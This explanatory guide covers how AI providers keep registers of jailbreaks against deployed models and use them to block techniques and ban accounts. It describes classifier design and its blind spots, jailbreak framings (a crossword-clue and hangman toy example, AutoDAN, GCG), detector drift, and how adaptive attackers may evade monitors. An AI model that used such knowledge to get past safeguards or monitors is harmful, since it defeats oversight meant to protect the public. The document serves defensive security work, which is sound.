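# Keeping a register of exploits against deployed AI models and using it to block and ban attackers

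## What an exploit register is and why model providers keep one

An exploit register is an AI model provider's running record of the known ways around its safeguards. Each entry describes one technique, its severity, the blocks against it and the accounts that have used it. Providers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, need a register because their models are useful for dangerous work as well as ordinary work. For example, a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. Providers forbid dangerous uses and build safeguards to enforce the rule, but some users look for ways past the safeguards, and the provider has to keep track of what they find.

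Providers do not always use the word "register". *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about its model GPT-6 Astra, describes retesting the model against all the jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing. This requires a stored list of those jailbreaks.

### How a request reaches a deployed model

A deployed model is one that people outside the company can use, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send requests and receive answers. In both cases the model stays on computers that the provider or its cloud partner runs, so the provider can step in at several points as requests come in and answers go out.

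As the innermost safeguard, the provider trains the model before release to decline dangerous requests, and this works much of the time. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra on its own still let through about one request in twelve.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, score whether a request or an answer is harmful, and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design from Anthropic. The first stage checks every exchange and adds almost no computation, because it applies a simple formula to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. A high score sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate check, which decides whether to block it. Since a false alarm at the first stage only leads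 to some extra computation, the provider can set a very low threshold for flagging exchanges there. The classifiers also score the answer together with the question as the model writes it, because some answers look harmless until one knows what the user asked.

A block doesn't always end the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that in other cases the system adds instructions, without showing the user, that steer the answer away from harm.

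Review continues after the model has answered. Offline monitors examine past conversations, and because no user is waiting, they can take more time and computing power. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, notes that these monitors cannot step in immediately. They can, however, detect misuse that shows up only across many interactions. To find it, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. A pattern of violations can lead to a warning or, in severe cases, the closure of the account.

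### Exploits, jailbreaks and error rates

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and instructs it never to reveal an ending. A reader discovers that the bot names the murderer whenever the question is phrased as a crossword clue. The crossword framing is the exploit, a reusable way of making a deployed model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The question inside it, "who killed the colonel?", is the payload. Readers can use the same exploit with other payloads, so if the publisher blocks only questions about the colonel, the crossword framing can still reveal other endings.

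A jailbreak is an exploit, usually a way of prompting, that gets round a model's safeguards. The crossword trick is a narrow jailbreak if it works for one novel and a universal one if it reveals the endings of the whole catalogue. Researchers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of the test questions in a domain, while FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires more than three quarters in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI describes a universal jailbreak as a "reusable key".

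Anthropic adds a lesser category, the minor jailbreak, which makes sense only because the company deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin. For example, a cautious publisher of a murder mystery might forbid its bot to discuss the last chapter at all. A trick that gets the bot to describe the weather in that chapter gets past the classifier without revealing the murderer.

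Three rates describe how well all this works:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a detector wrongly flags, such as a pupil's question about how *Macbeth* ends.
- The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, such as the crossword clues that slip by.
- The attack success rate is the share of attempts with an exploit that get a harmful answer. If ten readers try the clue and three learn the murderer's name, it is 30%.

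In one experiment, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested a defence that bypasses the parts of a model most involved in a jailbreak. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. The false negative rate and the attack success rate were therefore both 22%, and the false positive rate was 6%. The first two rates are equal because the experiment tested only one defence. With several layers of defence, the attack success rate is usually lower than any one detector's false negative rate, because the model may still refuse a prompt that the classifier misses.

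A false positive rate of 6% would be too high for a commercial product, because it would mean 60,000 wrongful refusals in every million harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system silently alongside Anthropic's live traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. Their attack success rates are not directly comparable with those in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, because the two studies define success differently. Cunningham and colleagues call an answer harmful if it meets at least half as many points on a grading list as the answer of a model without safeguards. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* also counted answers that kept the attack's framing without containing anything plainly harmful.

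### The argument for responding to attacks

The case for a register starts with the claim that no safeguard stops every attack. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model. It had made much the same point earlier that month in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which contested an order based on one reported jailbreak, so the company had an interest in presenting imperfection as normal. But outside testing supports the claim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with their makers, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had examined.

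Good safeguards make a system slower and more expensive to break. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another that came out six months later. FAR.AI tested four current models in July 2026 and estimated that $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain it tried. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI modelled a low-effort attacker and held some attacks back, so a skilled attacker might be able to break the two stronger models for less.

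Attackers also reuse and adapt what already works. The 10-minute break came from a publicly known weakness that the expert only had to look up and apply. Some of FAR.AI's successful attacks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which it says a person could find in about fifteen minutes. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation. In *Rapid Response*, which argues for defending models in this way, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) expect an attacker to start from an existing jailbreak and modify it until it gets past an updated defence. Because attacks come back in altered form, a record of past attacks gives the provider information about later ones.

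The remaining premise is that a provider can update a separate classifier far faster than the model itself. Retraining the model could change its behaviour on every subject, so the provider has to check all of it again, whereas a classifier has one narrow job. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks. In June 2026 it took less than three weeks to train a classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique reported against Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that a classifier can learn to block a whole family of attacks from a few examples.

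This premise holds only for models the provider hosts. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy with the classifiers switched off, and the company cannot patch that copy.

From these claims Peng and colleagues conclude that providers should watch for new jailbreaks and respond quickly, instead of relying on a fixed defence to resist everything. They point to computer vision, where they quote a description of "limited progress" after a decade of research on inputs designed to fool image classifiers. Fixed defences have improved since they wrote. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks on the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. A register is still useful when fixed defences improve, because although there are fewer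 exploits to record, each took more effort to find, so closing it matters more.

### What the argument assumes

Rapid response depends on the provider seeing the attack in time. Peng and colleagues think this is most likely when most of the people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. To see attacks, providers also need to keep conversations long enough to study them. For Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data, a change that it said has real downsides with customers. A provider's register may contain nothing for months about a capable group that finds a jailbreak, tells nobody and uses it sparingly.

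The argument also relies on a single success doing little harm, so that the provider can fix the vulnerability before the damage adds up. There is some support for this in the case of biological and chemical weapons. The experts Anthropic consulted judged that most of the help a model could give would come in long processes that require repeated interactions, which gives the provider several chances to notice.

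Cyberattacks fit the assumption less well. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic says a single output can be serious enough to prompt a response by itself, for instance if it reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Blocking the jailbreak afterwards does not take that answer back. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate where one answer can cause substantial harm. Providers then rely mainly on blocking in real time, with a wide safety margin that produces more false positives.

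### Antivirus signatures and vulnerability lists

Security specialists have kept registers of malicious software and software flaws for decades. Antivirus programs compare files with a list of signatures, patterns typical of known malicious software, which the makers extend as new malware appears. Public vulnerability lists give each known flaw a number and a description, and a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates its severity. Like these lists, an exploit register helps people recognise a known attack when it returns, refer to the same weakness by the same name, and decide which weaknesses to fix first.

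Jailbreaks differ from software vulnerabilities in how they can be repaired. A software vulnerability sits in particular lines of code, and it is gone once the maker corrects them and customers install the fix. Anthropic acknowledges that software vulnerabilities are in general easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned from vast amounts of text, so there is no faulty line to correct. It also consists of ordinary language, which an attacker can keep rewording, so a signature that matches the exact wording misses paraphrases. The provider can train a classifier to catch the technique and most of its variants, but it cannot prove that the classifier catches them all. A stricter classifier also often refuses some innocent customers, whereas a software patch rarely locks them out.

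An entry in an exploit register remains useful after the exploit stops working, because the exploit may work again on a newer model. OpenAI therefore tests each new model against old jailbreaks.

### Techniques and the people who use them

A register tracks both attack techniques and the people who use them, so a provider can block the technique or ban the person. Blocking a technique protects against everyone who tries it, including users the provider has never heard of, but each attacker can come back with a different one. Banning an attacker removes someone who has shown an intention to do harm, whatever method they would have tried next, but the technique still works for everyone else who knows it.

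Sometimes only blocking or only banning makes sense. When a security researcher discovers a jailbreak and reports it, the provider has a technique to block but no reason to ban anyone. The UK AI Security Institute found that some systems answer certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, and a user who exploits such a gap may deserve a ban even though there is no technique to list in the register. A provider can also treat particular accounts more strictly without banning them, as OpenAI does by having Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk.

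In most serious cases, a provider blocks the exploit and bans the attacker, using the same investigation for both. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who review suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts involved and use their findings to improve classifiers.

The work runs in a loop. The provider detects an exploit in its own traffic or through an outside report, records the technique in enough detail for colleagues to recognise it, and rates its severity. It blocks the technique and any variants it can anticipate, and restricts or bans the accounts that used it to do harm. Then it tests whether the block holds against reworded versions and on the next model, and adds any attack that gets through to the register.

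## What to record about each exploit

A register entry should let a colleague who never saw the attack rerun it a year later on a different model and find out whether it still works. Providers have no common format to copy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products, run by AI companies, government agencies and others, and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Security researchers told them that long forms discourage reporting. A provider can require more from its own staff, and about a dozen fields cover what the later work needs.

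### The exploit and the evidence that it works

Each exploit's identifier should be a code with no meaning, such as EX-0017. A descriptive name would reveal part of the method to anyone who saw it in an email, and it would become inaccurate once people varied the method.

The entry should record the exploit separately from the payload. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) represents a malicious prompt as x = e ‖ p, an exploit e joined to a payload p, and keeps the exploit as a template with a placeholder for the payload. For the crossword trick against the publisher's chatbot, the template is the request to solve a clue, and the question about the colonel fills the placeholder.

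Splitting prompts by hand is slow when attacks arrive in large numbers, so Piet and colleagues had a language model do it, using a few worked examples. The model returned both the template and a copy of the payload, because either one is enough to recover the template if the other is wrong. It was right 95% of the time. They then ran each template with ten other harmful questions, each from a different harm category, and counted the categories that appeared in the answers. They counted categories rather than harmful answers because a model sometimes ignores the new question and answers the original one all ten times, which would give a perfect score to an exploit that works with only one payload.

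The formula suits single messages. Piet and colleagues left out attacks spread over several turns, and an entry for such an attack has to include the whole sequence. Other exploits change the payload itself, for instance by putting it into code, so the entry has to describe that change as well as the text around the payload.

A report that an exploit "worked on Claude" is too vague to act on. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, the API or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, since location affects which laws apply. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A register should also record which version of the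 safety classifier was running, because a provider can change the classifier without changing the model.

Model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. A success rate therefore means little without the number of trials. Three successes in 10 trials and 300 in 1,000 both give 30%, but a standard 95% confidence interval is 11% to 60% for the first and 27% to 33% for the second. When all n trials fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Thirty failures in a row therefore do not rule out an exploit that works one time in ten, and an attacker who can retry for pennies may find that rate good enough. The entry also needs the rule the testers used to count an answer as harmful, since researchers use different ones.

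The harm area is the subject the exploit gets answers on, such as malware or biological weapons, and it determines which specialists look at the entry. Testers should also list the areas where the exploit failed, because a blank could mean that it failed or that nobody tried it. The severity score sets the order of work. The reasons for the score should be recorded next to it, since a new variant may change them.

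### Origin, response and status

People have often used an exploit for some time before the provider hears of it. An entry therefore needs both the date staff learned of the exploit and the date of the earliest use they can find in stored conversations. The time from that first use to the block is how long the exploit could do harm.

The register records the source of each exploit report, which may be the provider's own monitoring, a researcher, a customer or a public forum. If a reporter supplies the conversation's ID, staff can retrieve the log instead of reconstructing the attack. Staff also need to know whether the exploit is already public. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this was critical for deciding what to handle first. Of the reporting forms the researchers reviewed, only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's had a field for it. The center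 is a software security group at Carnegie Mellon University.

For each block, the entry gives its version, the products it covers, the day it went live and the day anyone loosened or removed it. If the provider relaxes a classifier in May because customers complain about false positives, and an old exploit returns in June, the dates help identify the probable cause.

The account field should hold references to accounts, each with the reason it is linked to the exploit. Some of these accounts belong to researchers who tested the exploit to report it, and an investigator who sees only a list of names might treat them as attackers. Thin notes also limit what the provider can learn later. For example, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers only the 832 banned accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques.

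The status starts as "reported" and changes to "reproduced" once the provider's staff have made the exploit work. A failed attempt to reproduce it is no reason to delete the entry, because the tester may have been unlucky or used a different version. "Blocked" means a block is live and a retest has confirmed that it works. If the exploit or a variant of it gets through again, the status becomes "re-opened". The provider can mark an entry "retired" when none of its models needs a block against the exploit, but the template stays in the set of tests for future models.

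### A worked entry

Here is how the publisher's entry for the crossword trick might look on 10 March 2026, a week after a reader reported it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EX-0017 |
| Exploit | The user presents a question about the plot as a crossword clue and asks for the solution. Placeholder: [question] |
| Test payloads | Set P-02, in a separate store: ten questions about the endings of ten novels |
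| Model and product | Model 2.1 in the website chat, classifier version 30; phone app untested |
| Success rate | 12 of 40 trials (30%) on 5 March; success means that the answer names the murderer |
| Harm area | Endings of novels; no other area tested |
| First seen | Report on 3 March; earliest use in the logs on 24 February |
| Source | Email from a reader, with conversation code; not public |
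| Severity | Medium: works across the catalogue and takes no skill, but reveals one ending at a time |
| Family and variants | Word puzzles; no known variants |
| Blocks | Classifier version 31, website chat, live since 9 March; 1 success in 40 trials on 10 March |
| Linked accounts | Three references to the account system: one reporter, two users under review |
| Status | Reported 3 March, reproduced 5 March, blocked 10 March |

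The last result, one success in 40 trials, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 13%, so the publisher can be confident that the block helps but cannot yet claim that it stops nearly every attempt.

In April another reader gets a murderer's name by inviting the bot to play hangman. The publisher adds hangman to EX-0017 as variant B, since both tricks disguise the question as a word puzzle, and re-opens the entry. After extending the classifier to cover hangman, it retests the crossword version too, because retraining on one trick can weaken a classifier against another. At the end of May it prepares to move the bot to model 3.0 and runs both variants again, first without the classifier to see how the new model behaves by itself. The trial log now reads:

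| Date | Variant | Model | Classifier | Endings revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | A, crossword | 2.1 | Version 30 | 12 of 40 |
| 10 March | A, crossword | 2.1 | Version 31 | 1 of 40 |
| 3 April | B, hangman | 2.1 | Version 31 | 9 of 40 |
| 7 April | A, crossword | 2.1 | Version 32 | 0 of 40 |
| 7 April | B, hangman | 2.1 | Version 32 | 2 of 40 |
| 28 May | A, crossword | 3.0 | Off | 2 of 40 |
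| 28 May | B, hangman | 3.0 | Off | 14 of 40 |
| 28 May | A, crossword | 3.0 | Version 32 | 0 of 40 |
| 28 May | B, hangman | 3.0 | Version 32 | 5 of 40 |
| 29 May | B, hangman | 2.1 | Version 32 | 11 of 200 |
| 29 May | B, hangman | 3.0 | Version 32 | 27 of 200 |

The new model mostly resists the crossword trick without help. Hangman got through five times in 40 on model 3.0 and twice on the old model. That difference could easily be chance, so the publisher ran 200 more trials on each. The resulting gap of 27 to 11 is much less likely to be chance. A likely cause is that the classifier scores answers as well as questions, and the new model words its answers differently. The publisher marks variant B as re-opened for model 3.0 and leaves it as blocked for model 2.1. A single status for the whole entry would have been wrong for one of the two models, so the register needs a status for each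 pair of variant and model. Staff also add new rows to the log and never overwrite old ones, because they need the earlier results for comparison.

### Deciding what counts as a variant

Someone had to judge that hangman was a variant of the crossword trick, but a provider with thousands of prompts to sort needs software to propose most of the groups.

The simplest method is exact matching, which finds identical texts. It takes almost no compute and makes no false matches, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed. Edit distance allows for changes by counting the character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Do Anything Now* (2023), the study behind a collection of forum prompts called JailbreakHub, compared 1,405 jailbreak prompts this way, linked every pair above a similarity threshold and ran a clustering algorithm on the result. It found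 131 groups, over 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts. Some of those small groups may be separate tricks, but edit distance would also split families into small groups because it compares spelling, and a French translation of the crossword prompt, for example, would share few of the original's characters.

To compare meanings, a provider can use embeddings. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

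similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| is the length of the arrow that list a represents. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Security researchers asked Longpre and colleagues for matching by meaning, because slightly reworded copies of one report could otherwise flood the system.

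The comparison should use only the exploit templates, not the payloads. Comparing whole prompts would tend to group them by novel rather than by trick, because a crossword clue about the colonel is closer in meaning to a plain question about the colonel than to a crossword clue about another novel.

Exploits with similar wording may work in different ways. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared models' activations when they read a harmful request with and without each jailbreak, then plotted the differences. Jailbreaks of the same type clustered together, even machine-generated strings that are meaningless to people and differ from prompt to prompt. In the Vicuna models, related types such as poems and other fictional framings also lay close together, though this pattern was weaker in two other models. The paper cautions that clusters resembling groupings by meaning don't necessarily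 reflect a shared underlying process.

Human reviewers therefore have to settle the doubtful cases, and they need a criterion. A practical one is whether a block trained on one exploit also stops the other. By that test the publisher's decision was debatable, since the crossword classifier still let hangman through in 9 of 40 trials. Reviewers could instead compare the underlying weaknesses. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts AI vulnerabilities into 31 classes by where in the system they arise, from the training data to the interface. These classes are less practical for reviewers because often nobody knows which part of a model is at fault.

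Grouping exploits too broadly hides ones that still work. If the publisher had pooled its March trials of the crossword trick with its April trials of hangman, both under classifier version 31, the classifier's poor result against hangman would have looked better than it was, and the family might have kept its "blocked" label. Broad grouping can also be unfair to users, by linking someone who tried a weak version of a trick to a family with a high severity score.

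Splitting variants of one exploit into separate entries makes a large problem look like many small ones. Thirty entries with two accounts each attract less attention than one entry with sixty accounts. Engineers may also write thirty narrow blocks where one broader block would do, and each extra entry adds to the tests for every new model. Grouping different exploits together seems more dangerous, because staff have no reason to look for an exploit they believe they have blocked. Recording trials separately for each variant in a family limits the damage from either mistake, because a reviewer can later split or merge families without losing results.

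### Public collections

A provider can fill part of its register from public sources, though some, such as JailbreakChat, are now mostly of historical value. JailbreakChat was a website, active from early 2023 to 2024, where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 snapshots of it from the Internet Archive and found 76 distinct single-message exploits with a placeholder for the payload. They used the votes to estimate which exploits were popular on each day in 2023. Votes are weaker evidence of success than trials, because they don't record how often each voter tried an exploit or what counted as working.

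JailbreakHub covers Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites up to December 2023. It holds far more prompts, but Piet and colleagues found its labels too unreliable for training a detector, which the collection was never meant for. Of the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks, they confirmed about 900 as universal jailbreaks. Most of the rest were single-purpose role-play scenarios, harmful questions with no jailbreak, or harmless text. A provider that imported the whole set would fill its register with entries that describe no reusable exploit.

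A provider can take shared names for the family field from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. The techniques are too general to serve as tests, because each covers many different prompts. ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence behind it, so a reader can tell one that has worked in a laboratory from a more established one. MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains the catalogue, has expanded it quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 further techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies from the latest phase of work, as well as a move to monthly releases. EC-Council, which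 certifies security professionals, puts the total at 170 techniques and 57 case studies.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to a provider's register. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a rebuild around general-purpose AI that added 277 reports, including jailbreak scans from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme. AVID's *Database* sorts reports by strength of evidence. An "issue" rests on one or a few samples, an "advisory" on several incidents, a "measurement" on data and a metric, and a "detection" on a measurement that passes a critical threshold. A provider could grade its own entries the same way. AVID also separates reports of single occurrences from vulnerabilities, which are recurring failures, much as a register separates variants from families. But it has stopped adding vulnerabilities until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is.

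The AI Incident Database collects AI harms reported in the news. A provider can use it to see which kinds of misuse cause real damage, which helps with filling in the harm area and severity fields. But news stories rarely include the prompt, the model version or a success rate, and they usually appear after the harm has happened.

Identifiers from public collections are worth storing in each entry, because they let two companies confirm they are discussing the same technique without exchanging the prompt. Public collections can't replace a provider's own register, though, because they can't record which of its blocks are live or which of its customers used an exploit.

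### The register as a hazard

An exploit register holds working attacks, some not yet blocked, alongside details of people the provider suspects of misuse. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of flaws is a target for attackers looking for unpatched ones. Their reporting system keeps no central copy. The reporter creates the report, can download it, and chooses who receives it. A provider, however, has to store its entries for retesting, so it must restrict who can see which parts of the register.

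Few people need a whole entry. Engineers who train classifiers use the templates but not the account details. Investigators need the accounts, the dates and a general description of the exploit, and only occasionally its exact wording. The software that tests new models can fetch templates itself, so nobody has to open them to run the tests. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, similarly gives developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public part.

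FLARE-AI also scans free text for personal information and replaces each reporter's identity with a one-way hash, a code that a computer can calculate from an email address but cannot turn back into one. The same address always gives the same code, so staff can see that two reports come from one person without knowing who it is. Someone with a list of likely addresses could still hash them all and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation, and storing the key separately from the hashes, prevents this.

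Some evidence, such as child sexual abuse material, should never enter a register. Possessing this material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it. FLARE-AI stops reports involving it at the first stage and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Child-safety experts suggested a separate, sanitised record that names the affected model and notes the risk. A register that stores exploits separately from payloads can also keep the exploit template for testing with payloads from another harm area.

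Different parts of an entry should be kept for different lengths of time. A template is useful for as long as the company releases models. The conversation it came from may be deleted sooner, for example after the 30-day retention period that Anthropic requires with Fable 5, so staff have to extract the template and the trial results before then. Account details should have their own deletion date, tied to the investigation or the ban.

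Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for processing personal data, to collect no more than its purpose needs, and to keep the data no longer than necessary. It sets no fixed period, so the provider has to choose one and be able to justify it. The most likely lawful basis is "legitimate interests", which the regulation's preamble connects with preventing fraud and securing networks, but the provider must weigh its interest against the user's. The regulation gives stricter protection to conversations that reveal someone's health or politics and to information about criminal offences, which may include a note that a user tried to write malware. Prompts can also name people who never agreed to the provider's terms, such as the intended victims of a scam.

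People can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, for its deletion. A provider may have grounds to refuse while it is investigating misuse or enforcing a ban. Data protection law still covers hashed data as long as the provider can link the hash to the person. If the provider stores account details separately from the exploit records, it can delete one person's data and keep the exploit, its trial history and its blocks.

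## Finding new exploits in live traffic

A provider has to find an exploit among millions of ordinary conversations before it can record it. It can check each request before the model answers, the answer afterwards, and an account's conversations over days or weeks. Checking requests mainly catches attacks that resemble earlier ones, but checking answers can reveal a technique that nobody has recorded yet. The publisher of detective novels, for example, would check questions for crossword clues, answers for murderers' names, and accounts for a reader who asks about a different suspect's alibi each evening until only one suspect is left.

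### Request detectors go out of date

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a request detector loses accuracy. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023. The benign queries come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks are those the researchers confirmed in JailbreakHub. For the other 3,000, they simulated ten attackers a day, each choosing one of the 76 exploits from JailbreakChat. Novices tended to pick exploits with many net votes, and experts tended to pick those whose votes were rising quickly. Nearly every jailbreak had its own harmful question as a payload, so a detector could not do well by memorising a few common questions.

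A small language model was trained to tell jailbreaks from benign requests, using human labels for the first month of data. Without retraining, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months because the exploits in circulation had changed.

Retraining the detector every week on new human labels would fix this, but labelling all the traffic by hand costs far too much. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead. Each week, the current detector labelled that week's requests, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far, treating its labels as correct. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, a detector that was never retrained missed 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every request did no better than self-training.

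Exploits changed slowly, so last week's detector could still label nearly all of this week's requests correctly. Otherwise, learning from its own labels could easily have made the detector worse. The method needs enough human labels at the start and frequent retraining. When the researchers gave the detector one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained it only monthly, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, against 4.5% for a detector they never retrained. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector found most uncertain, to save money, also removed the benefit of retraining.

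Two features of the dataset probably make self-training look more effective than it is. Three quarters of the jailbreaks come from only 76 exploits, so the same ones return week after week. The researchers also dated each JailbreakChat exploit from the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the earlier period when few people knew about it and a provider would most like to find it.

The detector did badly on techniques unlike those in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two methods that generate jailbreak text automatically. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that got a harmful answer and 14% of the GCG prompts that did.

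### Testing a suspicious prompt after the answer

To find unfamiliar techniques, the same researchers built a second system, which they call active monitoring. It ignores how a prompt is worded and tests whether the prompt works as a reusable exploit:

1. A moderation classifier scores the model's answer to each request. Only requests that got a harmful answer go further, because the remaining steps cost too much to run on all traffic.
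2. A language model extracts the exploit template, as it would for a register entry, and the software retries it with ten harmful questions from different categories on a small test model. The researchers chose questions that their test models refused when asked plainly but answered when a well-known jailbreak surrounded them. An answer is therefore evidence against the template.
3. The moderation classifier judges the ten answers. If they cover at least five harm categories, the system reports the template as a jailbreak.

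At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had got a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, including failed ones, though this matters less because many of those prompts had not worked on the model. The self-trained detector missed only 0.2% of all jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, so it is much better for familiar attacks. But active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts, and its accuracy did not decline over the ten months.

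The two systems also make different mistakes. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% got a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. Some of active monitoring's false alarms came from harmless prompts containing words such as "wound" or "abuse". Others came from harmful questions with no jailbreak, which the test model, Mistral 7B, sometimes answered anyway. A provider would do better to run the test on its own model, since a template that works on a weakly protected model may fail on others. A successful test produces something close to a draft register entry, with a template, a set of trials and a list of harm areas.

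Both systems have a narrow scope. Piet and colleagues covered only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work with any payload. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The miss rates are therefore best read as what a provider might achieve against people who copy jailbreaks from websites. A skilled attacker who tests prompts against the provider's defences would probably evade detection more often.

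### When nearly all requests are harmless

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and runs a detector with a false negative rate of 0.3% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 997 attacks and misses three, but it also flags 9,999 harmless requests. Only about 9% of the roughly 11,000 flagged requests are attacks.

For N requests, a attacks, a false negative rate m and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

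share = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (N − a)f]

A detector that missed nothing would raise the share only from 9.07% to 9.09%. For the same traffic, the share depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, as the table shows with the miss rate held at 0.3%.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 9% |
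| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 17% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 91% |

In JailbreaksOverTime, by contrast, one query in six is a jailbreak, so more than 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. If attacks were as rare as in the example, a detector that labels its own training data would be wrong about nine in ten of the requests it calls jailbreaks. Retraining on those labels could teach it to flag more harmless requests. A provider that wants to use self-training on live traffic should probably have people check a sample of the positive labels first.

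Checking 11,000 flags by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 370 hours, or a full working day for 46 people, and most of the conversations they read would be harmless. A slower, more accurate second check can shorten the queue. If it kept 99% of the attacks and only 1% of the harmless requests, about 1,090 flags would remain, and nine in ten would be attacks. Those rates are optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones the first check wrongly flagged.

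Reviewers can also save time by grouping flagged prompts by template before reading them. A thousand attacks in a day may use only a few dozen exploits, and reading a few examples of each is enough for the register.

Automatic bans need stronger evidence than automatic blocks. A customer whose harmless request is blocked can usually rephrase it, so a provider might accept 10,000 wrongful blocks among 10 million requests. But if it banned every account at the first flag, it would ban about ten innocent customers for every attacker, assuming each flag came from a different account. Heavy users would be most at risk, since someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day has a 78% chance of at least one false flag within 30 days.

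A strike rule, which restricts an account only after several flags in a set time, greatly reduces wrongful restrictions if false flags fall at random, but they often don't. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful, so a keen player could collect several flags in one evening. Before banning anyone, a provider therefore needs evidence other than repeated flags from the same classifier, such as a person's reading of the conversation or a pattern across the account.

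### Attacks spread over several messages

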